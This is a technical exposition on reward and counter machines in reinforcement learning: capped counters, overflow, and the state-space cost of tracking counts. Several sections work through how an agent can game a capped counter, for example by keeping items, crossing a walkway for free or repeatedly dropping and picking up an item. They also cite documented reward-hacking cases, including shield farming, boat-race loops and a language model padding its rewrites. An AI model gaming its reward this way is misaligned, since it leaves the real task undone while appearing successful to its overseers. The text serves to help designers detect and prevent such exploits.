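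Agents learn less reliably when the monitor's whole state is hidden from them, rather than just the count. Donnelly and colleagues compared their agents with RMLGym, an earlier framework that takes rewards from the same kind of monitor but doesn't show the agent the monitor's state. They fixed N at 1, trained for 1,000 episodes and tracked the success rate over the last 50. Agents that saw the state learned the task, with or without intermediate rewards, but the RMLGym agent did not learn it reliably. When that agent stands next to C, it cannot tell whether it has already seen A and B, so the same move sometimes leads towards the reward and sometimes to failure. Donnelly and colleagues chose the RMLGym settings with a systematic search on this task, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result. With N = 1 there is hardly anything to count, so the agent was missing the phase of the task.

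### Numbers outside the declared events

The main grid experiment of Donnelly and colleagues looks like a test of capped counters. The agent sees A only once, and that square gives it a number N. It must then see B and C, and see D N times. They trained 20 times for each value of N from 1 to 10. They compared their own reward machines, written in the Runtime Monitoring Language, with counter machines used with either ordinary or counterfactual Q-learning.

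For N up to 3, all three methods learned the task. The counter machine with counterfactual updates was fastest and the one with ordinary Q-learning was slowest. The agents received different rewards, so this ranking does not reflect the learning methods alone. The counter machines gave 1 for each step of progress and −1 for failure, whereas the other agents received 10 each time the monitor state changed, in addition to the 100 and −40 mentioned above.

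For N above 3, both counter machines failed, while the Runtime Monitoring Language version succeeded for every value up to 10. The counters can hold any whole number, but the list of events that the machines could read was limited. Donnelly and colleagues had declared the events "A with value 1", "A with value 2" and "A with value 3", each with a transition that adds that number to the counter. When the square gave a 4, the machines had no transition for it. Donnelly and colleagues give this explanation and note that they chose 3 arbitrarily.

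The remedy is therefore to add events and transitions, not to raise a cap. With seven more of each, the same counter would work for every N up to 10. The Runtime Monitoring Language makes these additions unnecessary because an event declaration can contain a variable that matches any number, which is convenient when the range is large or unknown.

The two limits also produce different errors. If N is 5, a counter machine with events declared up to 3 and an unbounded counter can't process the number, so the agent never completes the task and the failure is visible in the training results. A machine with events declared up to 10 and a saturating cap of 3 reads the 5 but stores a 3, and gives the full reward after three visits to D. The agent then appears to succeed in every episode, and a designer would have to count the visits to D to notice the error.

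## Returning everything that was taken: how a full counter can be exploited

In the letter grid, the environment set the count, so the agent skipped visits only when N happened to be large. An agent that controls the count can fill the counter on purpose. Whether it gains by doing so depends on which events raise or lower its reward.

### Taking twelve items and returning five

Suppose an agent works in a warehouse, where it can take items from a shelf and put them back. It should leave with nothing. The events are "take", "return" and "leave". A counter machine for this task needs one control state and one counter, which rises by 1 with each take and falls by 1 with each return. The machine gives a reward if the counter is at zero when the agent leaves; otherwise the agent fails. A return at zero leaves the counter at zero.

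With a saturating cap of K = 5, the agent can take 12 items, return 5, and earn the reward while holding 7:

| | After 5 takes | After 7 more takes | After 5 returns | On leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items held | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Counter | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0, so the machine pays |

The same plan works for every cap K. After K + m takes, the counter is at min(K + m, K) = K. The agent then makes K returns, which bring the counter to zero, and leaves with m items and the reward. This holds for any m, so only the stock on the shelf and the length of the episode limit the surplus. The cap can let an agent earn the reward while still holding items, but it cannot block the reward for an agent that has returned everything. The capped counter never exceeds the number of items held, so it is at zero when the agent holds none.

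The reward for leaving alone gives the agent no reason to overfill the counter, because the agent could earn it by walking straight out. Suppose each take also earns 1, for a job the agent does with the item, and a successful exit earns 20. Every action takes one step, and an episode lasts at most 18 steps.

- With the unbounded counter, the best plan is to take eight items, return all eight and leave. This earns 28.
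- With the counter capped at 5, the best plan is to take 12, return 5 and leave. This uses all 18 steps and earns 32.

The seven missing items are worth nothing to the agent once it has done the jobs. It keeps them because returning them would take seven steps.

### Violations that cost nothing

Counters can also record things that the agent should avoid. Suppose a robot loses 10 each time it crosses a marked walkway, and each crossing saves it time worth 2. With an unbounded counter every crossing is a net loss of 8, so the robot stays off the walkway. Now suppose the designer caps the counter at K = 3 and calculates the penalty from the change in its value. After the third crossing the value stops changing, and further crossings are free. The net value of V crossings is

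2V − 10 · min(V, 3).

This is negative up to V = 14, zero at V = 15, and 50 at V = 40. The penalty is now fixed at 30, so the robot gains by incurring it whenever it can make more than 15 crossings. A cap of 5 would raise the penalty to 50 and the break-even point to 25 crossings.

The exploit depends on whether the designer attaches the penalty to an event or to a change of state. A capped machine copies the reward of each transition, so a penalty for the event "crossing" still applies when the counter is full. A penalty for a change of state no longer applies, because a crossing at the cap doesn't change the state. Designers do attach rewards to changes of state, as Donnelly and colleagues did in the letter grid.

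A low cap can miss most of what an agent does. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how many invalid actions language-model agents took, on average, after the first one in each episode. On one set of 128 test episodes, agents trained without a small additional penalty averaged 9.87, and agents trained with it averaged 4.65. A counter capped at 1 would have recorded none of these later actions.

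Agents can also learn to produce extra events when those events carry no penalty. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) compares rewards for an agent that answers chemistry questions with software tools. One reward gave credit for necessary tool calls and did not penalize others. The agent trained on it made 18.33 calls per question, when an average of 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of episodes it used up its budget of calls without giving an answer. Under three rewards that penalized surplus calls, the number of calls per question stayed within 0.1 of the number needed. Under the first reward, surplus calls carried no penalty from the start, whereas the robot must first incur one, so the case shows only what an agent may do once the counter is full.

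### Putting an item down and picking it up again

Suppose a designer wants an agent to collect five items, and rewards progress by giving it 1 each time the counter rises. Setting K = 5 limits how many items the agent can hold at once, but it doesn't limit the total reward to 5. If the agent can put an item down without a penalty, it can pick the item up again and earn another 1.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, picking up one item and then alternating between putting it down and picking it up is worth

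1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3.

The agent does slightly better by collecting all five items first, which is worth 4.90, and then alternating, which adds γ⁶ + γ⁸ + … ≈ 47.3. The total is 52.2, more than ten times the value of collecting the items and stopping. Without discounting, the total grows without bound.

The unbounded counter has the same flaw. If the supply of items never ran out, the agent could pick up a new one at every step and earn a total of 100. The cap forces the agent to spend every other step putting an item down, which roughly halves the rate of reward but doesn't otherwise limit the total.

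Trained agents have found this kind of loop. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of such behaviour, including one from Mikayel Samvelyan about agents that fought battles in the game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some shields recharge over time, and the agents learned to wait for this and damage them again instead of destroying the units. A shield has a maximum, as a capped counter does, and the agents earned reward each time it fell but lost none when it rose. *AI Finds A Way* also describes the better-known case of a boat-racing game, in which an agent circled a lagoon to hit three targets that kept reappearing. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

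### How close the documented cases come

There appears to be no published case of a trained agent exploiting a capped counter in a reward machine. The warehouse, the walkway and the five items are invented examples. The closest documented case involves a limit on text length. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a short-video service and is retrained every week. The model had to stop at a maximum length, but the original reward had no term for length or for reaching the limit, and the model learned to gain reward by writing at length. Wen and colleagues then added two factors that reduce the reward, one for excess length and one for any rewrite that the limit cuts off. The second is comparable to a small penalty for every event that arrives when a counter is full.

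In some older cases, a number wraps round to zero instead of stopping at its maximum. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Feldt used simulated evolution in 1997 to design brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved designs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulation gave a perfect score for a gentle landing. In another case, an exploit made a game's counter roll over many times and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. In the warehouse, a counter that wrapped round would be even easier to exploit than a capped one. With values from 0 to 5, the sixth take would set it back to zero, and the agent could leave without returning anything.

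These cases show that optimisation can find errors at the edge of a number's range and loops in which a quantity repeatedly refills. They don't show how often an agent would discover the warehouse plan, but the convergence theorem for Q-learning gives a reason to expect that a tabular learner would.

### Why tests miss the change

The capped machine contains no error that a program could report. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe reward machines as able to specify arbitrary rewards, and a machine that rewards leaving with seven items is as valid as any other. The agent that exploits this machine is optimal under its rewards. Its training curve looks better than that of an agent that does the intended task, since it reaches 32 instead of 28.

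Tests in which the count never exceeds K show no difference, because both machines go through the same values. A test that exceeds K must also bring the capped counter back to zero, since the error affects the reward only after that. For K = 5, the shortest history that exposes the cap has 12 events: six takes, five returns and the exit. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven takes and returns before the exit, only this one gives a different reward.

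For K = 20, the shortest such history has 42 events, and a tester who chose takes and returns at random would produce it about once in 2.2 trillion attempts of that length. Raising the cap therefore makes the error harder to find by random testing. A learning agent can find it more easily, because each additional take earns 1 and brings the agent closer to exceeding the cap. A designer who knows the cap can test K + 1 takes, K returns and an exit directly.

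The reward alone may not show whether an agent did the task. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small room with four dirty cells and a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. An agent trained on the sensor's count finished with a reading of 23 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Another, trained with a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, also finished with 23 and delivered two units. Osei could tell them apart only because the program recorded deliveries separately.

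Comparing an agent's score with the best possible score doesn't reveal a miscount if the machine defines that best score. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on small automata and divided their success rates by the highest rate achievable on each. One task had five states and rewarded a running balance of zero at the end, much like the warehouse. Saturation would merge K − 1 and K, but no event in that automaton leads from two different states to the same one, so it cannot saturate. Instead, repeating any one event must return it to its starting state within five steps. The agents learned the task well, but a perfect score would mean only that they had steered the automaton to the right state. This is not a fault in Allchin's study, where the automaton is the task, but a designer who used such an automaton to approximate a real balance would need some other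 way to check it.

### Overflow states and new maximums

One repair is to move the agent to an overflow state, where it earns nothing more, if it takes a sixth item while holding five. This is the rejecting rule, except that the episode may continue. In the warehouse example, the agent can still take five items and return them, take three more and return those, and then leave. It earns 28, as much as with the unbounded counter. The cap is now conservative because it rules out holding eight items at once and returning them all, but the agent loses nothing by avoiding that plan. It would lose reward if a job required holding more than five items at once.

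An overflow state is less reliable for penalties. If the robot's fourth crossing leads to a state that gives no reward or penalty, that crossing ends later penalties along with later rewards. The robot then stays within the limit only if the rewards it would lose outweigh the penalties it would avoid. Attaching the penalty to the event is simpler and needs no counter.

To stop the agent from collecting reward by repeatedly picking up the same item, the designer can reward it only when the count reaches a new maximum. The machine must then store both the current count and the highest count so far, which for K = 5 means 21 possible pairs instead of six counter values. Alternatively, the machine can give a reward of −1 whenever the count falls. The table gives the discounted value of two plans under each rule, with γ = 0.99 and K = 5.

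| Reward rule | Collect five and stop | Collect five, then put down and pick up forever |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each rise | 4.90 | 52.21 |
| +1 for each rise, −1 for each fall | 4.90 | 4.42 |
| +1 for each new maximum | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| γ × new count − old count | 0 | 0 |

Charging for falls limits the total for every plan. If c₁, c₂, … are the counter values after each step and the counter starts at zero, the discounted rewards add up to

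(1 − γ)(c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …).

The weights add up to 1, so this is an average of counter values and cannot exceed K. The last rule in the table is a form of potential-based shaping, which Osei uses to guide the cleaning agent. It rewards progress early and takes the same amount back over time, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It is suitable for guiding the agent towards some other reward, but not for rewarding the items themselves.

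Some experimental evidence supports rewarding a maximum. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent searched for situations in which a mobile robot might be dangerous. When its reward was a sum over time, it repeatedly created medium-risk situations instead of looking for serious ones. Extra rules that ended the sequence early reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The researchers then scored each sequence by its highest single reward and found no further instances of the behaviour in those test runs. Without discounting, rewarding each increase in the maximum gives the same total, because the increases add up to the highest value reached. However, this was one case study, and its score was a level of risk, not a count.

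A limit on total reward does not guarantee that the agent will learn the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three "needs", numbers between 0 and 1 that grew over time. They gained reward when a need shrank and lost reward when it grew, and picking up the key reduced one need. By an argument like the one above, the needs could contribute at most 0.75 total reward. Yet in nine training runs with fast-growing needs, the agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly.

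Metoyer then tested those nine agents on 200 layouts. Every episode in which they failed the task had a discounted return of −0.53 or less, whereas on every layout some path completed the task with a return of at least 0.96. The agents had therefore learned a loop that earned less than completing the task, even under their own reward. The two needs they neglected had reached their ceiling of 1. Once a need is at its ceiling, neglecting it further adds no penalty, just as crossing the walkway adds none after the third time.

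### Keeping the true count outside the machine

A program can record the true count as a whole number that neither the reward machine nor the agent uses. This adds no states to learn over, so the number needs no cap. In the warehouse, the program would record how many items the agent holds at each rewarded exit, and a count of seven would show the exploit immediately.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, measures performance in this way in its boat race. The agent should sail clockwise round a track, and its performance is its clockwise motion minus its anticlockwise motion over 100 steps. Sailing back and forth therefore scores zero, however much reward the agent collects.

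Wen and colleagues show why such records are useful. Before releasing each new version of their model, they checked three measures related to reward and four others, including the length of its output and how often it stopped by itself. They detected the drift towards long rewrites through the four other measures. If they had checked only the reward measures, they would have judged the same model to be an improvement.

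The record should keep each episode's count, since an average can hide large counts. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares two agents with nearly the same average return. One had a budget of one violation per episode and exceeded it in 0.4% of about 2,400 episodes. The other had a budget of 0.5 violations per episode on average, which it met on average but not in every episode.

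Recording the count doesn't change what the agent learns, because the reward stays the same. The designer still has to repair the machine and retrain the agent.

### When overflow becomes an escape

An overflow state can create a new exploit if it ends the episode and completing the task yields a negative total reward. Suppose the warehouse door stays locked until the agent has sorted a large delivery, which takes 400 steps. The agent receives 1 for finishing and −0.01 for every step, a common way to encourage speed. An agent that completes the task gets a total of 1 − 4 = −3. An agent that takes six items in its first six steps overflows the counter, ends the episode and gets −0.06. The optimal agent therefore takes six items immediately instead of sorting the delivery.

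With n steps of sorting left and no items in hand, finishing is worth 1 − 0.01n and overflowing is worth −0.06, so finishing is better once fewer than 106 steps remain. The agent never reaches that point because it starts with 400 steps left, when overflowing is better.

Letting the episode continue after an overflow doesn't solve the problem if the overflow state gives zero reward at every later step. The machine also outputs the per-step penalty, so zero reward means that this penalty stops too, and the state is worth exactly as much to the agent as the end of the episode. The per-step penalty therefore has to continue after an overflow. If it does, and the episode can last 1,000 steps, overflowing leads to a return of −10 and the agent is better off finishing the task. The designer could instead end the episode with a one-time penalty, which in this example must be greater than 2.94. A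 large penalty is risky when the agent may exceed the cap by accident. In the letter grid, for example, a penalty for failure could make it best to stop halfway.

*RLVP* (2026) reports a related failure, which it calls the inaction trap. When its agents learned from a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, they avoided the penalty and completed no tasks in any training run. The warehouse has a reward for the outcome, but it is too small to make up for what the agent loses by earning it.

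The same weakness affects a guarantee that Osei proposes for the cleaning robot. The sensor's count rises by the number of deliveries plus the number of gaming events, which are instances of dirt that the robot covered or failed to deliver. If the program ends each episode once K gaming events have occurred, deliveries can fall short of the rise in the count by at most K. The guarantee holds, but an agent can satisfy it without delivering anything by ending the episode immediately. If each step reduces reward, ending immediately may be the agent's best plan. Osei trained agents only with a fixed penalty, so the experiments don't test this early-ending version.

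Osei also mentions action masking, which removes an action from the agent's choices. In the warehouse, the program would block "take" whenever the counter is at 5. No history could then exceed the cap, so the cap would be exact and the agent would have no overflow to exploit. Masking requires control over the environment as well as the reward, and it rules out any job that needs six items at once.

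## Office deliveries and a maze: how many states a cap costs

A designer can avoid the errors in the warehouse by setting the cap above any count that an episode can produce, but this makes the agent's table larger. With a single counter, the table grows in proportion to the cap, which is often manageable. It grows much faster with several counters, and faster still when the machine must also remember the order of events.

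### Two counters in the office

Bester and colleagues use the office grid for a task that needs two counters. At the start of each episode, the environment puts a random number of letters in the mail room. The agent collects them, makes one coffee for each, and delivers the letters and coffees to the office. It fails if it breaks a decoration, or if it makes or delivers the wrong number of items.

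The machine has to use the number of letters twice, to check the coffees and then to check the deliveries. If it had one counter and lowered it with each coffee, the counter would be at zero once the coffees were ready, and the machine could not check the deliveries. Two counters are enough. Suppose the agent hands over one letter and one coffee at each delivery. A machine with one control state per stage can then work as follows:

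- Collecting: each letter raises the first counter by 1.
- Making coffee: each coffee lowers the first counter by 1 and raises the second by 1.
- Delivering: once the first counter is at zero, each delivery lowers the second by 1. The machine pays when the second counter reaches zero.

Anything else leads to failure, including a coffee when the first counter is at zero. The machine that Bester and colleagues use also has three non-terminal states, one for each stage, and it stays the same size however many letters there are. The equivalent reward machine has a state for every combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the largest number of letters.

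With |S| environment states, |U| control states and m counters that each run from 0 to K, the number of non-terminal product states is

|S| × |U| × (K + 1)^m.

The table applies this to an office with 100 cells, three control states and two counters.

| Largest number of letters, K | Reward machine states, one per combination | Product states | Reward machine states the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
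| 3 | 48 | 4,800 | 10 |
| 10 | 363 | 36,300 | 66 |
| 100 | 30,603 | 3,060,300 | 5,151 |

Raising the cap from 10 to 100 multiplies the number of product states by 84. Adding a third counter would bring the total to 399,300 product states at K = 10 and about 309 million at K = 100.

The last column is smaller because the formula includes combinations that never occur. In this machine the two counters together never exceed the number of letters, so they can't both be full. The control state is also redundant, because the counter values already show what the agent may do next. That leaves one state for each pair of values *a* and *b* that add up to *K* or less, or (*K* + 1)(*K* + 2)/2 states. No reward machine can use fewer, because each pair needs different actions to earn the reward. If the agent collects no more letters, it must make *a* coffees and then *a* + *b* deliveries. The smaller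 machine is about a sixth of the original size when *K* is large, but the number of states still grows with the square of *K*.

### Writing the large machine

Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate their reward machines, and they argue that such machines are hard to write and check. Bester's 2024 thesis measures the complexity of the programs that built the machines by their cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. The programs for the reward machines were considerably more complex than those for the counter machines.

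For each label, the designer of a counter machine must specify one transition for every combination of control state and zero-test results, which is 3 × 2² = 12 transitions in the office. The reward machine needs 363 at K = 10.

However, a designer who wants a capped machine doesn't have to write those 363 transitions by hand. A program can generate them from the 12 by looping over the control states and counter values, and its length doesn't depend on K. The designer can then check the 12 transitions and the rule for the cap. The complexity Bester measured is therefore a reason to start from a counter machine, but not to leave the counters uncapped. The size of the agent's table is harder to avoid.

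### One real step, many updates

With four actions, the table for the office at K = 10 has 145,200 entries. Ordinary Q-learning updates one entry after each step, so the agent has to reach every combination of cell and counter values and try every action there. Counterfactual Q-learning needs much less experience. After each real step, the program applies the machine's rules to the observed label from every combination of control state and counter values, then uses each resulting reward and successor in the usual update for that combination's table entry. Only the machine's real control state and counters carry over to the next step.

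Suppose the agent has collected three letters and makes its first coffee. The real counters go from (3, 0) to (2, 1). From the same step, the program also learns that a coffee completes the set at (1, 2) and is one too many at (0, 3), where it ends the episode in failure, so the agent learns to avoid a fourth coffee without ever making one.

These extra updates are valid because the machine doesn't affect the environment. Walking to the coffee location has the same result regardless of the counter values, so one observed move is a fair sample for all 363 combinations. The agent therefore only needs experience of 400 cell-action pairs, whatever the cap. Bester and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

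The argument fails if the machine influences the environment. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* covers a case where the automaton's state changes the transition probabilities. A real step is then a valid sample only for automaton states with the same probabilities. Action masking in the warehouse creates a similar restriction. If the program blocks "take" when the counter is full, a step in which the agent took an item is not a valid sample for a full counter, and the program should leave the full-counter entry out of the update.

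### What the office experiments found

In 2023, Bester and colleagues reported that, over five trials, their counter machine with counterfactual updates learned the office task significantly faster than reward machines did with the equivalent method. But Bester's thesis proves that the two methods need equally many samples when the reward machine covers every count up to the bound, because each real step then produces the same updates for both machines.

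The experiment in the thesis agrees with the proof. The environment had one to three letters, so K = 3 would be an exact cap, and each agent trained for 100,000 steps. The two counterfactual methods performed almost identically, and both did far better than ordinary Q-learning. Their advantage was larger than on the letter grid, which Bester attributes to the harder task. Ordinary Q-learning gets a reward to learn from only when the agent completes the task, and an agent acting at random completes a harder task less often. The later result is more credible because a proof supports it. It means that unfolding the counters into states doesn't increase the experience the agent needs if it learns with counterfactual updates.

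A large machine can still make other methods perform worse. When Bester added the automatic intermediate rewards of Toro Icarte and colleagues to the counterfactual updates on the office task, the reward-machine agent did no better than ordinary Q-learning. Bester attributes this to the method working badly on large automata. A version of the method that Bester designed for counter machines did better than counterfactual updates alone.

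Counterfactual updates also take computing time. Each real step requires 363 updates at K = 10 and 30,603 at K = 100. Restricting the updates to counter values that have already occurred would leave out the impossible pairs.

The number of configurations still matters when a neural network replaces the table. Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a memory and trains the network on random samples from it. In Bester's version, each real step adds one entry for every combination of control state and counter values. Bester tested these counterfactual entries on the shorter letter task, with patterns of increasing length. As the patterns got longer, an ordinary agent's memory contained fewer rewarded steps, but with counterfactual entries the amount of reward in the memory stayed almost constant.

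### Coding a path as a number

The order of the letters doesn't matter in the office, but Varricchione and colleagues also describe a maze where the order of events does. The agent has to find a treasure and then retrace its path to the exit. If it went up and then right to reach the treasure, it must go left and then down to return.

A stack suits this well because the machine only needs to read the top entry. On the way out, the machine adds each direction to the top of the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the direction on top, which the machine then removes.

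A counter machine has to store the same path in whole numbers. Varricchione and colleagues give the directions up, down, left and right the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and treat the path as a number in base 4. At step i, counting from zero, the machine adds 4^i times the value of the direction. The path right, up, left has the code

3 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 35.

Because "up" adds nothing, the paths "right" and "right, up" both have the code 3. The machine therefore also has to track the number of steps.

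There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 paths of ten steps, so a counter that holds their codes needs over a million values. Including shorter paths brings the total to 1,398,101. Walls don't reduce this total, because the direction event depends on the action the agent chose, not on whether it moved. In a deterministic maze with a fixed starting point, the path determines the agent's position, so having 100 cells doesn't make the product state space 100 times larger. But each extra step of memory multiplies the number of paths by four. In the office, making room for an eleventh letter only raises the number of combinations from 363 to 432.

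The arithmetic is also slow. A counter machine can only add fixed amounts, but 4^i keeps changing, so the machine has to build up each addition from smaller ones. Varricchione and colleagues add 4 repeatedly. If the tenth move is to the right, the machine must add 3 × 4^9 = 786,432, which takes 196,608 additions of 4.

### Why no other code is shorter

A cleverer code could speed up the arithmetic, but it could not reduce the number of values. Varricchione and colleagues show this with a simpler problem, adapting an argument from work on counter machines in the 1960s. A marked palindrome is a string of zeros and ones, followed by the mark x, followed by the same string in reverse. For example, 011x110 is one. Consider any counter machine that recognises them:

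1. Take two different strings of length m, such as 011 and 010.
2. Suppose the machine has the same control state and counter values after both. It must then give the same answer to both whatever comes next.
3. Let x110 come next. The first string is now a marked palindrome and the second is not, so the same answer is wrong for one of them.
4. The machine must therefore have a different configuration after each of the 2^m strings of length m. Its number of control states is fixed, so the number of combinations of counter values has to grow in proportion to 2^m.

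The same comparison gave one state per count for letters and coffees, but here it applies to sequences. The maze has four directions, so the number is 4^m.

Using more counters doesn't make the agent's table smaller. Two counters that each run from 0 to 1,023 have 1,024² = 1,048,576 combinations, so the table is as large as it would be with one counter that runs to about a million.

Varricchione and colleagues state that for an episode of n steps, the number of states grows at least in proportion to 2^n, because the mark might never come and the machine has to store everything it reads. A designer who knows the episode length could use somewhat fewer states. A string that takes up more than half the episode leaves no time for its reverse, so the machine can go straight to a failure state when a string gets that long. This halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential.

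The argument also applies to the stack, since it only requires that equal configurations lead to equal answers. With four directions, a stack has as many possible contents as there are paths. But a stack of up to n symbols has only n + 1 possible contents, the same as a counter, if there is a single symbol, as in the letter grid. Varricchione and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between counters and stacks case by case.

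A machine can also cap the length of the path it stores. Under the rejecting rule, a machine that stores ten moves gives no reward for paths to the treasure longer than ten moves. The cap is conservative, and raising it by one move makes the table four times larger.

### Four agents in three mazes

Varricchione and colleagues trained the same four kinds of agent as on the letter grid, now with the base-4 code in the counter machine.

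| Maze | Top of stack | Whole stack | Counters, ordinary | Counters, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | learned | learned | learned | did not learn |
| 10 × 10 | learned | did not learn | did not learn | did not learn |
| 20 × 20 | learned | did not learn | did not learn | did not learn |

The number of possible move sequences helps explain why the larger mazes are so much harder. A treasure in the corner opposite the exit is at least 8 moves away in the smallest maze, 18 in the next and 38 in the largest. There are 65,536 sequences of 8 moves, about 69 billion of 18 and about 7.6 × 10^22 of 38.

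The results for the two counter agents don't measure the effect of table size alone. Varricchione and colleagues ended each episode after a maximum number of steps or a limit on real time, whichever came first. They think the slow arithmetic made many episodes run out of time before the agent could finish. A program that stored the path code as an ordinary number could update it in a single operation and would avoid this problem. The agent that saw the whole stack is a better test of table size, because it had as many possible memory contents to learn over without the slow arithmetic. It still failed in both larger mazes.

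Counterfactual updates were among the most effective methods on the letter grid, but they made things worse here. After each real step, the program has to go through every combination of counter values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The agent that used these updates was the only one that failed even in the smallest maze. Counterfactual updates reduce the number of real steps an agent needs, but they are useful only if the program can compute them all after each step in a reasonable time.

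In another experiment, the agent had to find a safe location, bring several treasures back to it one at a time, and then return to the exit, retracing its path each time. Varricchione and colleagues left out the counter agents because of the exponential growth. The agent with the top symbol learned the task in both a 10 × 10 and a 20 × 20 maze, while the agent with the whole stack learned it in neither.

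### Limiting what the agent sees

The agent that sees only the top symbol of the stack succeeded because the length of the path doesn't affect the size of its table. Varricchione and colleagues call its policy a top-k policy, with k = 1. The agent chooses its actions from its position, the control state and the top k symbols, while the machine keeps the full stack. With four directions and k = 1, there are five possible views of the stack, including an empty one. A maze with 100 cells and the four control states of their machine gives 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 combinations, however long the path. With k = 2, there are 21 views and 8,400 combinations.

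The agent loses nothing in the maze by seeing so little. On the way out, the shortest route to the treasure doesn't depend on its earlier moves. On the way back, the top symbol alone determines the correct move.

For other tasks, a designer can apply the sufficient condition from the letter grid to states that look the same to an agent with k visible symbols. If such states always have the same value and the same best actions, the best top-k policy is as good as the best policy without that limit.

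Checking this requires solving the full problem, which the designer wanted to avoid. Limiting the stack to the episode length makes the problem finite, but in the maze it still has exponentially many states. A designer can run the check on a small maze, but extending the result to larger mazes requires a separate argument, such as the one about the top symbol.

### When the hidden part matters

Varricchione and colleagues also built an example in which a limited view reduces the reward. At the start of each episode, the machine puts between one and five paint symbols on the stack, one for each stain. The agent requests soap, and a request for i units carries a penalty of i/(i + 1). One large request carries a smaller total penalty than several small ones, so the best plan is to request one unit per stain, all at once. They trained five agents, which saw between one and five symbols. The more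 symbols an agent saw, the better it did, and only the agent that could see all five reached the best possible result.

Every symbol on this stack is the same, so an agent that sees only the top k symbols knows the exact number of stains when there are fewer than k, and otherwise knows only that there are at least k. This is a saturating cap on the agent's observation. If leftover soap is wasted, an agent that sees one symbol does best to request five units every time, for a penalty of 0.83. Requesting the right amount would bring an average penalty of 0.71. The cap makes the agent less efficient but doesn't change which behaviour earns the reward, because the machine still stores the true count. With a saturating cap in the machine itself, as in the warehouse, an agent can earn reward for failing the task.

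An agent sometimes does better when it sees the top two symbols on the stack instead of only the first. In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, the stack holds the types of location the agent must visit, such as a clothing store and then a shopping mall. Each type can have several locations, so an agent that also sees the second type can choose a store close to a mall. Varricchione and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning with a hierarchical method, in which the agent learns a policy for each subtask and another for choosing between them. With eight deliveries and the hierarchical method, the agent that saw two symbols learned fastest. With ordinary Q-learning, only the agent that saw one symbol learned the task reliably, and the agent that saw the whole stack stayed at the lowest possible score. Extra information can therefore improve the best available policy but make it harder to learn.

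A limited view can also help an agent with tasks longer than those it trained on, because it needs no separate table entries for the longer stacks. When Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight, the hierarchical agents with one or two visible symbols learned to complete the longer task.

The office task needs a different version of this method, because a single stack can't check three equal numbers. The agent could instead see whether each counter is at zero. With 100 cells and three control states, this gives 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 combinations, whatever the cap. Knowing which counters are at zero should be enough to choose between making another coffee and starting the deliveries, although Varricchione and colleagues tested only stack machines.

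### Bounded counters without the extra states

Software that searches text for patterns has a similar size problem. A pattern may require up to 800 repetitions of a character, and a program that turns each count into a state can run out of time or memory. In *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction*, Holík, Lengál and colleagues instead keep the counters as variables that a transition can compare directly with a constant.

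One of their examples is a pattern that matches a text if the letter k + 1 places from the end is an a. This is the earlier problem of checking whether an A occurred exactly M events ago. A deterministic automaton without counters needs 2^(k+1) states for it, or 2,048 when k = 10.

The automaton that Holík and colleagues construct uses one counter for each recent a to record how far back that a is. The control state records only how many of these counters are in use. After the text "aab" the counters are at 1 and 2, and after "aabb" they are at 2 and 3. The control state is the same in both cases, and each further b raises both counters until the older a is too far back to matter. The automaton has k + 2 control states and k + 1 counters. For k = 10 it needs 12 control states instead of 2,048.

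Holík and colleagues tested their method on 2,361 patterns from practical sources such as network security tools. With a one-minute limit per pattern, it failed to finish on 110 patterns, compared with 238 for the standard method. On patterns that both could handle, it averaged 241 states and the standard method averaged 4,543. For one industrial pattern, 12 states and two counters replaced 200,132 states, and the smallest possible automaton without counters still had 65,193.

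This doesn't make the table smaller for an agent that learns over the counter values. With k = 10, the counters can record any of the 2^11 = 2,048 selections of the last 11 positions. The comparison used for palindromes shows that a correct automaton must distinguish all of them, whether with states or counters. A tabular agent that observes the counters therefore needs 2,048 rows for each environment state, as it would with the unfolded automaton. A text search doesn't need such a table because it stores only the current counter values.

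The compact form can still be useful for writing, storing and running the machine. It may also help an agent that learns with a neural network, since the network could take the counter values as numerical inputs and treat similar values alike. A designer could instead show the agent only the control state and the results of the automaton's comparisons. This would keep the table small, but, as when an agent sees only the top of a stack, it could lose reward if the best action depended on the hidden values.

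## Episodes of fixed length and discounted rewards

The warehouse agent exploited its cap of 5 by taking 12 items and returning 5 in an episode of 18 steps. A cap of 18 would have prevented this, because no agent can take more than 18 items in 18 steps. A cap equal to the maximum episode length is therefore safe for any task. Discounting has a similar but weaker effect, since it makes late rewards count for little.

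### A cap that no episode can exceed

Suppose an episode has at most H steps, the counter starts at zero, and one step raises it by at most d. Then the cap K = H × d is exact:

1. Before the first step the counter is at 0.
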